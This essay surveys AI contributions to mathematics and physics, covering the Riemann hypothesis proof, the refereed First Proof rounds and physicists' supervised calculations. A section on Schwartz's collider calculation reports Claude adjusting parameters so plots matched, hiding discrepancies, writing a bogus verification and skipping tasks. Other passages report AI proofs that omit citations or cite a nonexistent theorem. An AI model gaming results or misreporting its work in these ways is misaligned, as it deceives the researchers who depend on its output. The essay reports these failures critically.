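Although the inequality is simple and the earlier papers supplied many of the tools, Maynard's remark is evidence against the view that AI only carries out ideas people have already had. The new idea was a way of looking at known objects, though, not a new theory. Whether it is a new method in the full sense depends on whether other mathematicians find uses for it.

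Claude also chose the question. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it tried 650 ideas without success. After Sumner encouraged it to try again, about 60 agents worked for a day and a half and found the result on this related problem instead. Only two of them developed the key ideas, and 30 tried to add new ones but failed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took the result as further evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve problems people give it.

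### Two proofs about the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in part of the strip where they could lie. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker one. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł and Dunn were well placed to judge because they had pioneered some of the techniques.

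The proof of the full hypothesis in November is much harder to assess. Its outline is fairly simple. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum runs over every n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. G measures how far the primes depart from their expected distribution. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of the constant log 2π. If some zero had a real part θ greater than ½, G would keep making swings of about the size of y^θ, which is eventually far larger than √y.

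*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how the proof excludes such zeros. It shows that certain combinations of sums like G stay below a limit only slightly larger than √y, throughout ranges of y that start at values as large as one likes. This rules out any zero to the right of the line and, because the zeros are symmetric about the line, any to the left.

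The hard part is proving the limit. Alpöge traces the argument to Stepanov's proof of an analogous theorem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument depends on multiplicity, meaning that a function vanishes several times over at the same point. Mathematicians detect this by differentiating, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Alpöge says he steered the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude suggested chaining together √X lifts for a sum up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

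Theta lifts are a known tool, but using a chain of them that gets longer as the numbers grow may be new. If specialists find no precedent and can apply the approach to other problems, it would have a good claim to be a new method, with the credit shared between Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge reports that it also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions. That would be a first application beyond the original problem, though the two problems are very closely related.

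Other comments on the proof's novelty carry less weight. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of "the new ideas in this proof". But they had spent the previous day checking that the proof was correct, which a computer can do without anyone understanding the ideas. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* takes the opposite view, that the argument so far appears to rely only on existing kinds of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the accompanying analysis automatically. The two comments are compatible, since an idea can be new without being a new kind of mathematics.

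Better evidence will have to come from people who can read the argument, but the Lean version has 17 million lines. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge estimated that a version in ordinary prose would run to about 60,000 pages, after admitting that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) builds on a shorter version by Sernau and an exposition by Rubinstein to give a short derivation, but it leaves one of the arithmetic bounds unproved. That bound belongs to the hard part of the argument, where any new method is most likely to be.

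Romik predicted that for at least a year, any breakthrough proofs by AI would be fairly short and would mostly find counterexamples or rare objects. The Riemann proof has already contradicted both parts of this prediction. It is not an isolated exception, since Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples.

The significance of proving the Riemann Hypothesis, at least, can be judged without hindsight. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that people had named this problem in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. With earlier successes, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. That suspicion is harder to sustain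 for a problem named in advance, although Alpöge guided Claude, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

### Results and understanding

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they say that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks and racing to solve them.

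The proxy worked well when people did the solving, because a person who proved a famous conjecture nearly always came to understand something new. An AI can produce the proof without anybody learning why the theorem holds. The Riemann proof, two months after the statement, was an extreme case. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

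De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and propose that an argument should count as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and learn from it. Under that definition, the Riemann hypothesis would remain unproved until someone explained the Lean code. The definition seems too strict, because it makes it harder to say that a proof is correct but that nobody understands it yet.

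djbinder gives a good reason to value the results themselves: mathematics is cumulative, and a theorem stays proved. This matters especially for the Riemann hypothesis, because many published results assume it is true. Those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption, and mathematicians can use them without reading any of the 17 million lines.

Understanding can also come later. Mathematicians made sense of the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and Brian found a new question to study in the hypergraph solution. But someone has to do that work, and explaining another mathematician's theorem usually earns less credit than proving it first. Tao argued in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, which McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs, including finding the "right proof" of a result after the first proof.

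The two sides disagree less about the hypergraph solution than about the Riemann proof, even though the Riemann hypothesis matters far more. Brian could read the hypergraph solution, see which inefficiency it removed and plan further work from it. People who rate a problem in advance can judge the value of knowing that a statement is true, but they can only guess how much mathematicians will learn from the proof.

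## First Proof: referees grade AI proofs of results that people had already proved

In First Proof, each contributor takes a result from current research, releases the statement and holds back the proof. Mathematicians then read the AI's whole argument and can compare it with the proof they already have. The name comes from baking, where the first proof is the rise of a whole batch of dough before the baker divides it.

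This avoids some of the difficulties with open conjectures. Every problem has a short solution, so an AI's failure cannot be explained by the problem being impossible. The contributors remember how long they spent on each problem, so they know roughly how hard it was. No AI can look up their proofs. However, somebody has to read every answer, because two correct proofs of a theorem may have almost nothing in common, whereas TheoPhysEval's organisers could compare one number with another.

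### A first round without referees

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions with encrypted answers in early February and decrypted the answers on 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger works, with proofs of about five pages or less. Anyone could attempt them by any method. The organisers had no funding or grading scheme and thought ten questions were too few for a benchmark.

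OpenAI used an internal model that it was still training. The model solved two problems at first and, an OpenAI researcher estimated, at least three more as training continued. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged five of its ten proofs likely to be correct. It had also believed its proof for problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary. Staff suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems, the staff chose the best of a few attempts.

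Google's agent Aletheia answered six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that nobody intervened while it worked and that most of the experts they consulted accepted all six answers. They emailed the answers to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline.

Choosing the best of an AI's attempts can raise its score as much as giving it hints. Google ran two versions of Aletheia; one solved four problems and the other five. The team reported six by picking the better answer to each problem, and it admits that this drew on its own expertise. If a model could prove a lemma 30% of the time, an expert choosing from five independent attempts would have a correct proof 83% of the time.

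Feng and colleagues also ask whether a proof is still autonomous if a person only asks the AI to clarify a step. They think it could be, if the transcript is public and the request contains no mathematical ideas. But on problems this hard, only an expert would know which step to ask about. OpenAI's staff made such requests, and the company published examples that simulate them.

There was no official count of correct solutions. OpenAI's five solutions and Google's six together cover eight problems, all except 1 and 3. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported that AI had also solved problem 3, although their solution was still under audit.

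Experts who read a proof closely could still disagree about whether it was good enough. Problem 8 asks whether a certain kind of surface with flat faces can always be smoothed. Five of seven experts accepted Aletheia's proof and two thought it incomplete, but none found an error. Feng and colleagues allowed a correct proof to need "minor revisions", and the experts disagreed about whether the vague passages in this one needed more than that.

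### Stricter rules in June

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers had found some of the February answers nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work people had done. For the second round, they ran every system themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) accepted only systems built on publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer them without human help.

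The contributors' proofs were at most eight pages long. The contributors wrote statements in advance about what was new in their arguments and how hard the problems had been. Before the final selection, they tried the candidate problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and those models solved none of the ten that the organisers chose. The scores would therefore probably have been higher on a random sample of lemmas.

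Thirty referees reviewed 39 answers, with two or three reading each one. The answers carried animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, to hide which system had written them. The editors used the referees' reports to give each answer one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two were passes. An answer with a gap could still pass if a referee was confident that a specialist could fix the gap without anyone needing to check the correction.

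The table counts the editors' decisions. Three of the systems were harnesses, software that calls a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given one prompt per problem.

| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
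| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine grades because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to that problem was essentially flawless, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil's might have been too. This is why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best system's score as six or seven. Momus also had technical trouble, so its single pass is a poor measure of what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do.

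For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems produced a proof that passed. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that this combined total is not a 70% success rate for any one system. Nine of the survey's authors worked on the UCLA harness. Even ProofCouncil's six passes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

The harnesses improved results less than their cost might suggest. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that its system passed six of the nine problems it answered, at about $350 each, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed four of the same nine at about $12 each. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and passed the same number of problems.

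### Hard for people, hard for AI

We can use the contributors' time estimates to examine whether the same problems are hard for AI and for people. The table covers the six problems with fairly definite estimates.

| Problem | Contributors' estimate | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7: topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1: computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4: metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
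| 10: operator algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5: random equations | Four or five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6: lattices | Four or five months | 2 of 3 |

Apart from the two problems that people solved fastest, the time people took does not reliably predict which problems the systems solved. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, suggests in 王 (2026), *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, that the unsolved problems had subjects and arguments further from the published literature, and were not necessarily harder. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team found that on some of these problems the AI missed one clever idea, while on others it had the right approach but could not complete the details.

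Problem 6 fits Williams's explanation less well. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy described their argument as "rather novel" and said there was little literature on the conjecture it came from. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem for $11.

The way the problem was set explains part of the gap between four months and $11. Greene and McCoy began with a harder question and had to discover that this result was true, whereas the prompt told the AI to prove it. A contributor's time includes this kind of searching, which a clear question can remove. On problem 7, for example, the contributors spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement before they looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

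### A pass did not mean publishable

Problem 2 shows how much a passing grade could leave out. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The problem adapted this result to a different class of maps so that nobody could simply quote the theorem. Schwartz wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

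Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places, even reusing the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The UCLA harness did not cite the paper either, although it cited two older papers on the subject. A referee whose identity was easy to guess called this omission "pretty shocking". Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged such work as plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

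All three answers nevertheless passed with minor revisions, because the organisers had told referees to give correct mathematics at least that grade, however bad the writing or citations. This makes a pass a fairly clean measure of correctness, but readers who take "minor revisions" in the usual journal sense will overestimate the answers. On problem 7, the referees agreed that the UCLA harness's proof was correct but not fit to publish.

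Bad citations could also hide a missing proof. Larry Guth's problem 4 asks for an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a nearly identical theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's papers, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5 it made a much subtler mistake. It cited a result as holding for every starting position when it holds only for *almost* every one, and that difference was the whole difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed a general tendency to prove routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

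### When the AI takes a different route

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 impressed the referees most. The problem's equation describes something like a string, fixed at both ends and shaken at random along its whole length. Wherever the string passes through height zero, it gets an infinitely sharp push. The question is whether the string can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution over its shapes that does not change with time.

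The contributors proved that it cannot, using asymptotic methods, which describe how the string behaves in the long run. They had explained in advance that the push is too irregular for several classical approaches, including one that uses Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing a random process with a simpler one.

ProofCouncil found a way to use Girsanov's theorem after all:

1. It broke time into carefully chosen pieces and used a result called the stochastic sewing lemma to bound the total effect of the push.
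2. The bound was small enough for Girsanov's theorem to compare the string with one that gets no push.
3. After any fixed time, shapes that have probability zero in the simpler string's equilibrium therefore also have probability zero for the original string.
4. A classical argument then shows that there is at most one equilibrium.

The third step is somewhat stronger than what the contributors had proved, because it holds after a finite time and not only in the limit. The contributors had also used the sewing lemma, but in a different way. All three referees graded the proof essentially flawless and asked only for clearer writing.

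The AI proof looks like a new combination of existing tools, since the sewing lemma, Girsanov's theorem and the final argument were all known. It is certainly not a copy of the contributors' unpublished proof, but to count as a new method it would have to be absent from the literature as well. The bound in the first step could become a method if other people use it on other equations.

A different route is even weaker evidence when a problem has many possible answers. Problem 9 is to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a collection of objects that they count. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all gave correct interpretations that differed from one another and from the human one. The referees found all three a little unnatural.

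Taking the same route as the human proof can sometimes be better evidence of originality than taking a different one. On problem 6, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro followed the same general strategy as Greene and McCoy. If their strategy was as novel as they believed, the model found an idea that it could not have read. This evidence is not conclusive, because the strategy may be the natural one to try and the novelty may lie in the detailed estimates. A referee also said that the model's version had "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", which would make it harder to reuse.

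### Nine out of ten in October

The third round, in October 2026, used proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four, and Anthropic's harness Siege solved three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. At least one system solved each problem.

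Both leading entries did better than their predecessors in June and cost less. But the problems and the grading had changed, and a difference of two or three problems out of ten could be chance.

This time the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. Four of ProofCouncil's answers received full marks for exposition, but a third of its answers received negative average scores.

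The organisers also penalised wrong proofs, because reading them wastes a referee's time. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a blank answer scored 0. If an answer is either completely right or completely wrong, and is right with probability q, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

It is therefore worth submitting only if q is above ½. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege declined to answer five problems. But the widely reported totals count only answers that scored at least 0.5, so a blank and a wrong proof both add nothing, and answering every problem still gives a system the best chance of a high total.

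### What the referees' work buys

Unlike a program that checks Lean proofs, referees can notice a borrowed idea or a surprising approach. First Proof also publishes the answers, costs, logs and referee reports, so outsiders can question any verdict. This openness matters because the project accepts donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests.

Some of the verdicts are clearly open to question. Problem 3 starts with non-negative weights that add up to 1, each of which is included independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which the included weights have at least a probability p of adding up to p or more, whatever the weights are. For instance, this fails at p = 0.4 with three equal weights, because at least two of them must be included to reach 0.4, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

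Nobody has a complete answer to problem 3. The contributors proved that the inequality holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture almost 40 years old. ProofCouncil missed this connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a new family, p = 2/k with k at least 6. The referees found this correct and novel enough for a pass. A stricter panel might have called it partial progress, which would have left ProofCouncil with five passes instead of six.

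Referees often disagreed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests automatic graders on proofs from the June round and, to have reliable verdicts, uses only those on which the referees agreed. Excluding one error-prone system left about 30 proofs, and the referees agreed on only 16 of them. Some of the disagreements may have been only between neighbouring grades, as when one referee called ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 flawless and another asked for clearer wording.

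Refereeing also takes a lot of expert time. In June, thirty specialists met for two days to read 39 answers, or about a day and a half of one specialist's time per answer. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its answers for about $12 each. The organisers also have to find new problems for every round, because the proofs of the old ones are online by then.

A team whose system misses a round therefore has no equivalent way to test it. The developers of one such system, Ansatz, ran it on the October problems and had a language model grade the results by comparing them with the published answers. The model did not review the proofs.

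## Supervised calculations: what the physicist did and what the model did

First Proof's organisers allowed no human help in the second round, which made its scores easier to interpret. A physicist who only wants a result has no reason to withhold help from an AI. In two calculations from early 2026, physicists chose the problem and stayed involved until the end, whereas the nine-loop run was nearly unguided.

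### An exception to a textbook rule

A gluon's helicity is plus or minus, depending on whether its spin points along or against its direction of motion. Textbooks teach that if exactly one gluon in a process has minus helicity, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the approximation with no loops. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Four of the five authors are academic physicists, one of whom also works at OpenAI. The fifth signed on OpenAI's behalf.

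The textbook argument that the amplitude vanishes relies on counting. The formula contains one polarisation vector for each of the n gluons, and each has to be multiplied by another polarisation vector or by a momentum. Physicists can choose the vectors so that the product of any two is zero. A nonzero term would then have to pair all n vectors with momenta, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2 momenta, so every term is zero.

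This choice is impossible if the momenta line up in a particular way, which the paper calls the half-collinear regime. Physicists can split the momentum of a massless particle into two halves. In this regime, the first halves are all parallel while the second halves are free to differ, and the vectors the argument needs would be infinite. In ordinary spacetime the two halves are not independent, so the exception requires complex momenta or a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, and no collider could observe it directly.

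### From 32 terms to four factors

In this regime, once physicists remove some standard factors, the amplitude depends only on one arrow in a plane for each gluon. Let s(a, b) be +1 if the shorter turn from arrow a to arrow b is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. For four gluons the amplitude is

A₄ = ½ [s(2,3) s(4,1) + s(1,2) s(3,4)]

The corresponding formula has eight terms for five gluons and 32 for six. It becomes much simpler when the minus gluon decays into all the others, which means that arrow 1 lies on one side of some line and the rest lie on the other. The six-gluon formula then reduces to a product of four factors, and the pattern suggests a formula for any number of gluons:

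Aₙ = ∏ ½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2+…+m)]

The product runs from m = 2 to m = n − 1, and 2+…+m stands for the sum of arrows 2 through m. Each factor is 1, −1 or 0, so the amplitude is also 1, −1 or 0.

One example uses the arrows (−3, −5), (1, 0), (1, 4) and (1, 1), which add up to zero as momentum conservation requires. Both s(1,2) and s(2,3) are −1, so the first factor is −1. Both signs in the second factor are +1. The amplitude is therefore −1, and the longer four-gluon formula gives the same answer.

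OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the general formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The proof has three steps:

1. A fact about weighted averages shows that one of the two quantities in the calculation is always zero for this kind of decay.
2. The recursion that builds each amplitude from smaller ones then collapses to a single term.
3. Rewriting that term with signs gives the formula.

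The published version takes about a page, so a specialist can check it without trusting the model. The authors also checked the formula by hand against the recursion and confirmed that it has properties every such amplitude must have, including the right behaviour when one gluon's energy goes to zero.

It is harder to say who had the idea. Guevara and colleagues credit AI with the conjecture and the proof, but they do not say who worked out the cases up to six gluons or who simplified them, writing only that "we find" the simpler form. The simplification may have been the hard part, since many physicists could guess the general formula after seeing four cases written as products. GPT-5.2 Pro may therefore have contributed anything from a fairly easy guess to most of the key insight.

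### What specialists made of it

The paper's title leaves out the restriction to half-collinear momenta, so someone who read only the title might think the textbooks were wrong. The textbooks are right about generic momenta. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, a specialist paper from August 2026, gives its own derivation of why these amplitudes vanish for more than three particles and mentions the half-collinear results as an exception. It thus treats the result as correct and worth citing, without suggesting that it overturned anything.

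The exception also had precedents. The three-gluon case was already known to be nonzero, and Guevara and colleagues cite earlier work by Edward Witten on where amplitudes of this kind can exist. They hope their result will resolve a puzzle about a simplified version of Yang–Mills theory, whose classical solutions are much richer than its tree amplitudes seemed to allow, but they say the role of the new amplitudes in the full theory "remains to be understood".

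In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard colleague of one of the authors, described the AI's contribution as one "sharp, challenging technical calculation" that a non-public version of GPT had done fairly autonomously, as far as he knew. He added that physicists still had to point the models in the right direction, because the models could not identify interesting problems. He was praising a difficult calculation within a project that people had designed, and a headline about an AI breakthrough would have overstated the AI's contribution.

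### The same idea for gravity

In March the same five authors released *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), which extends the exception to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Who did what is clearer this time because OpenAI published a transcript of the first exchange. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravity. The model solved the problem and wrote a preliminary draft.

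GPT-5.2 Pro used the directed matrix-tree theorem, a result from graph theory that turns a sum over branching networks into a single determinant. OpenAI calls this technique "beautiful and surprising", but the theorem is old, so the contribution looks like a new combination of known ideas. The authors had chosen the goal beforehand. They had already written in the gluon paper that the construction generalised directly to gravitons, and that the results should obey a certain infinite-dimensional symmetry, which two of them had helped to develop for gluons and gravitons in 2021. After further work with GPT-5.2 Pro, they confirmed that the graviton amplitudes obey this symmetry.

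Most of the time between the two papers went to checking derivations and writing up the results. OpenAI presents this as a significant shift in how research works, and it may be one. This use of time also means that the price of running GPT-5.2 Pro would be a poor guide to the cost of the graviton result. OpenAI gives neither that price nor the number of hours the physicists spent, so we can't tell whether the project was cheap.

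### A paper in two weeks

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, which he described in March. He chose a problem of the kind he would give a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear goal. He was confident he could do it himself, and he could check every step.

The problem concerns the C-parameter, C, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. Three particles alone cannot give a C above 0.75, which produces a kink in the predicted distribution called the Sudakov shoulder. Physicists calculate the distribution as a series in α, the strength of the strong force. Near the kink, each further power of α can come with two powers of L, the logarithm of the distance from the kink. If α is 0.12 and C is 0.01 away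 from the kink, αL² is about 2.5. Each correction is then larger than the one before, if we ignore numerical coefficients, and the series is useless there. Physicists instead use resummation, which adds up the largest terms of every order at once.

Schwartz first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and every leading model failed. He then set himself strict rules to see whether a model could succeed with supervision. He could give Claude only text instructions, and could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini.

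Schwartz had the three models draw up a joint plan of 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude worked through it in about two and a half hours, keeping a written summary of each task, but skipped half the tasks in the first stage until Schwartz noticed. By the third day, Claude had produced a 20-page draft. Before Schwartz read it properly, its equations seemed plausible and its plots matched expectations.

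### Results adjusted to look right

Claude had been changing parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the underlying mistakes. The table lists some of the problems Schwartz found and what it took to find or fix them.

| What Claude had done | What it took |
|---|---|
| Hidden a discrepancy instead of finding its cause | Schwartz questioned a term containing ln 3 that looked wrong |
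| Left one source of uncertainty out of a plot because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve | Schwartz looked into how Claude had made the plot |
| Asserted without derivation how low-energy radiation changes C | Schwartz told it to start again from first principles |
| Written a "verification" using coefficients that were not in the paper | Schwartz rejected the document |
| Replaced a formula in the code with a simpler one that left out the physics | Hours of debugging |
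| Taken the central formula from a different physical system | Hours of checking by Schwartz |

The last and most serious error was in the factorisation formula on which the paper depends. This formula splits the prediction into separate parts for the initial collision, the narrow jets of particles and the low-energy radiation between them. Claude had copied a version from elsewhere without adapting it, much as two agents in TheoPhysEval later did with the Page time. The formula looked natural, and even Schwartz did not notice the problem at first. Once he found it, he needed only a couple of sentences to tell Claude that the jet part was wrong and that it had to derive a new one, which it did correctly.

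The models caught some of each other's mistakes when they cross-checked their work, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which Claude then used. But Schwartz still found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. Three checkers that each missed a tenth of all errors independently would together miss only one in a thousand. Models that have learned from the same textbooks are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent checkers.

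Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard tests to apply, such as whether the answer reduces to known results in simple limits. Claude could carry out each test in about five minutes, while Schwartz thinks a student might have needed two weeks. This speed is a great help to an expert who knows what to ask for, but someone who doesn't might have stopped at the convincing draft on day three.

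### Fifty hours that a budget would miss

Claude used about 36 million tokens and went through 110 drafts, and the simulations took about 40 hours of local computing. At Opus 4.5's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the tokens would have cost about $350. Schwartz reports spending 50 to 60 hours of his own time. If a senior physicist's time costs $100 an hour, his supervision cost $5,000 to $6,000, or about 14 to 17 times as much as the tokens.

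A compute budget would include only the $350. It would also be a poor guide to what another user could achieve, because spending $350 without Schwartz would probably have produced the flawed draft. Cheaper models would make little difference, since halving the price of tokens would save $175, about the cost of two hours of supervision.

The model still saved a great deal of time, though how much depends on the comparison. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him and a student one to two years, but that includes time for the student to learn the subject. Working alone without AI, he would have needed three to five months. With AI, the project took two weeks, about seven to eleven times faster than working alone.

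Schwartz is confident that the final result is correct, and says other physicists are using it and comparing its predictions with data. The paper contains a new factorisation theorem, which he considers a valuable contribution to quantum field theory. In the acknowledgements, he credits Claude with performing all the calculations, including deriving the theorem, and himself with conceiving the project, guiding the AI and validating the work. This division of credit doesn't settle where the theorem came from, because Claude derived it only after Schwartz had discovered that the earlier version was wrong and identified the part that needed replacing.

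The paper is therefore strong evidence that an expert using Claude could do this kind of research in December 2025. It is much weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone, and the failed single prompt is a more relevant test of that.

### Problems that suit the model

By October, Schwartz had stopped trying to make Claude work like a graduate student. In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, he describes looking instead for "Claude-shaped" problems, which suit what current models do well. One kind is a problem that one field has struggled to solve, although another field already has the tools. Such problems suit language models because few people know both fields, while the models are trained on text about both.

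*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) presents a toolkit for such problems. A person sets the targets and standards, while a model, usually Claude, chooses and runs the programs and writes new ones where necessary. The programs compute every number, so no result depends on a model's judgement of what the answer should be.

The toolkit began with Feynman integrals, the integrals behind loop corrections. It finds many of them by a bootstrap like the one used for the nine-loop amplitude, but applied to one integral at a time. Where the known conditions don't fully determine an integral, the toolkit computes it numerically at a few points, to very high precision, and searches for whole numbers that relate the result to known constants. Given 1.644934… to enough digits, for example, the search finds that six times the number equals π². With too few digits it would find many false relations, so Schwartz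 accepts a relation only if its whole numbers are far smaller than those expected in a chance relation at that precision.

The final test guards against adjusted results. A formula with enough adjustable numbers can match any set of points used to construct it, just as Claude's plots had matched the simulation. The toolkit therefore compares each finished formula with a separate numerical calculation at new points, where the two must agree to at least 30 digits, which smoothing a curve can't achieve. Schwartz points out that this agreement is still numerical evidence and not a proof. The test also can't show whether anyone needed the integral.

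Thirty integrals have met this standard. Fifteen were already in the literature, and the results agree with the published answers. Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other fifteen. He writes that "no single ingredient" of the methods is new, and he describes his contribution as bringing them together in one place. People and AI again shared the direction of the work. According to *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, Claude kept to integrals involving only the simplest functions until Schwartz pushed it towards harder ones.

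### Correct but unremarkable

Claude then pointed out that the same integrals appear in statistics. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If all possible biases are equally likely beforehand, the probability of that particular sequence is

∫₀¹ x⁸(1 − x)² dx = 1/495

compared with 1/1,024 for a fair coin. The result favours a biased coin by about two to one. Many Feynman integrals have the same form, a product of polynomials raised to powers, so programs written for particle physics can compute the statistical ones exactly. The connection was not entirely new, since mathematicians had already calculated such integrals exactly for small statistical models. But biologists mostly estimate them by random sampling.

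The project extended into ecology, genetics and other subjects that Schwartz did not know well. DeepTech reports that he and 19 collaborators started with about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields over three months. Not all of the candidates were seriously attempted, so 36 out of 400, or 9%, is not a success rate. When Claude reported a major result in physics, Schwartz could tell whether it was true, and often it was not. He could not check results in other fields himself, so he began asking specialists.

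Nearly all of them said they could find no fault with the technique, but that the result was of little interest. Schwartz's post describes many of the early connections as "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable".

The ecology project shows what the specialists added. According to neutral theory, chance alone could explain which species in a forest thrive and which die out. In 2005 an ecologist derived an equation for testing the theory, but nobody had solved it for a large real dataset until Claude did so for a closely studied forest in Panama. Claude found that the mix of tree species was changing 4.5 times as fast as the theory allows. James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the calculation but expected most ecologists to be unimpressed, because they already knew that chance could not explain everything. He suggested subtracting the part that chance does explain and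 studying what was left, where competition and natural selection must be acting. His suggestion led to a simple model of the life history of trees that fits the data well.

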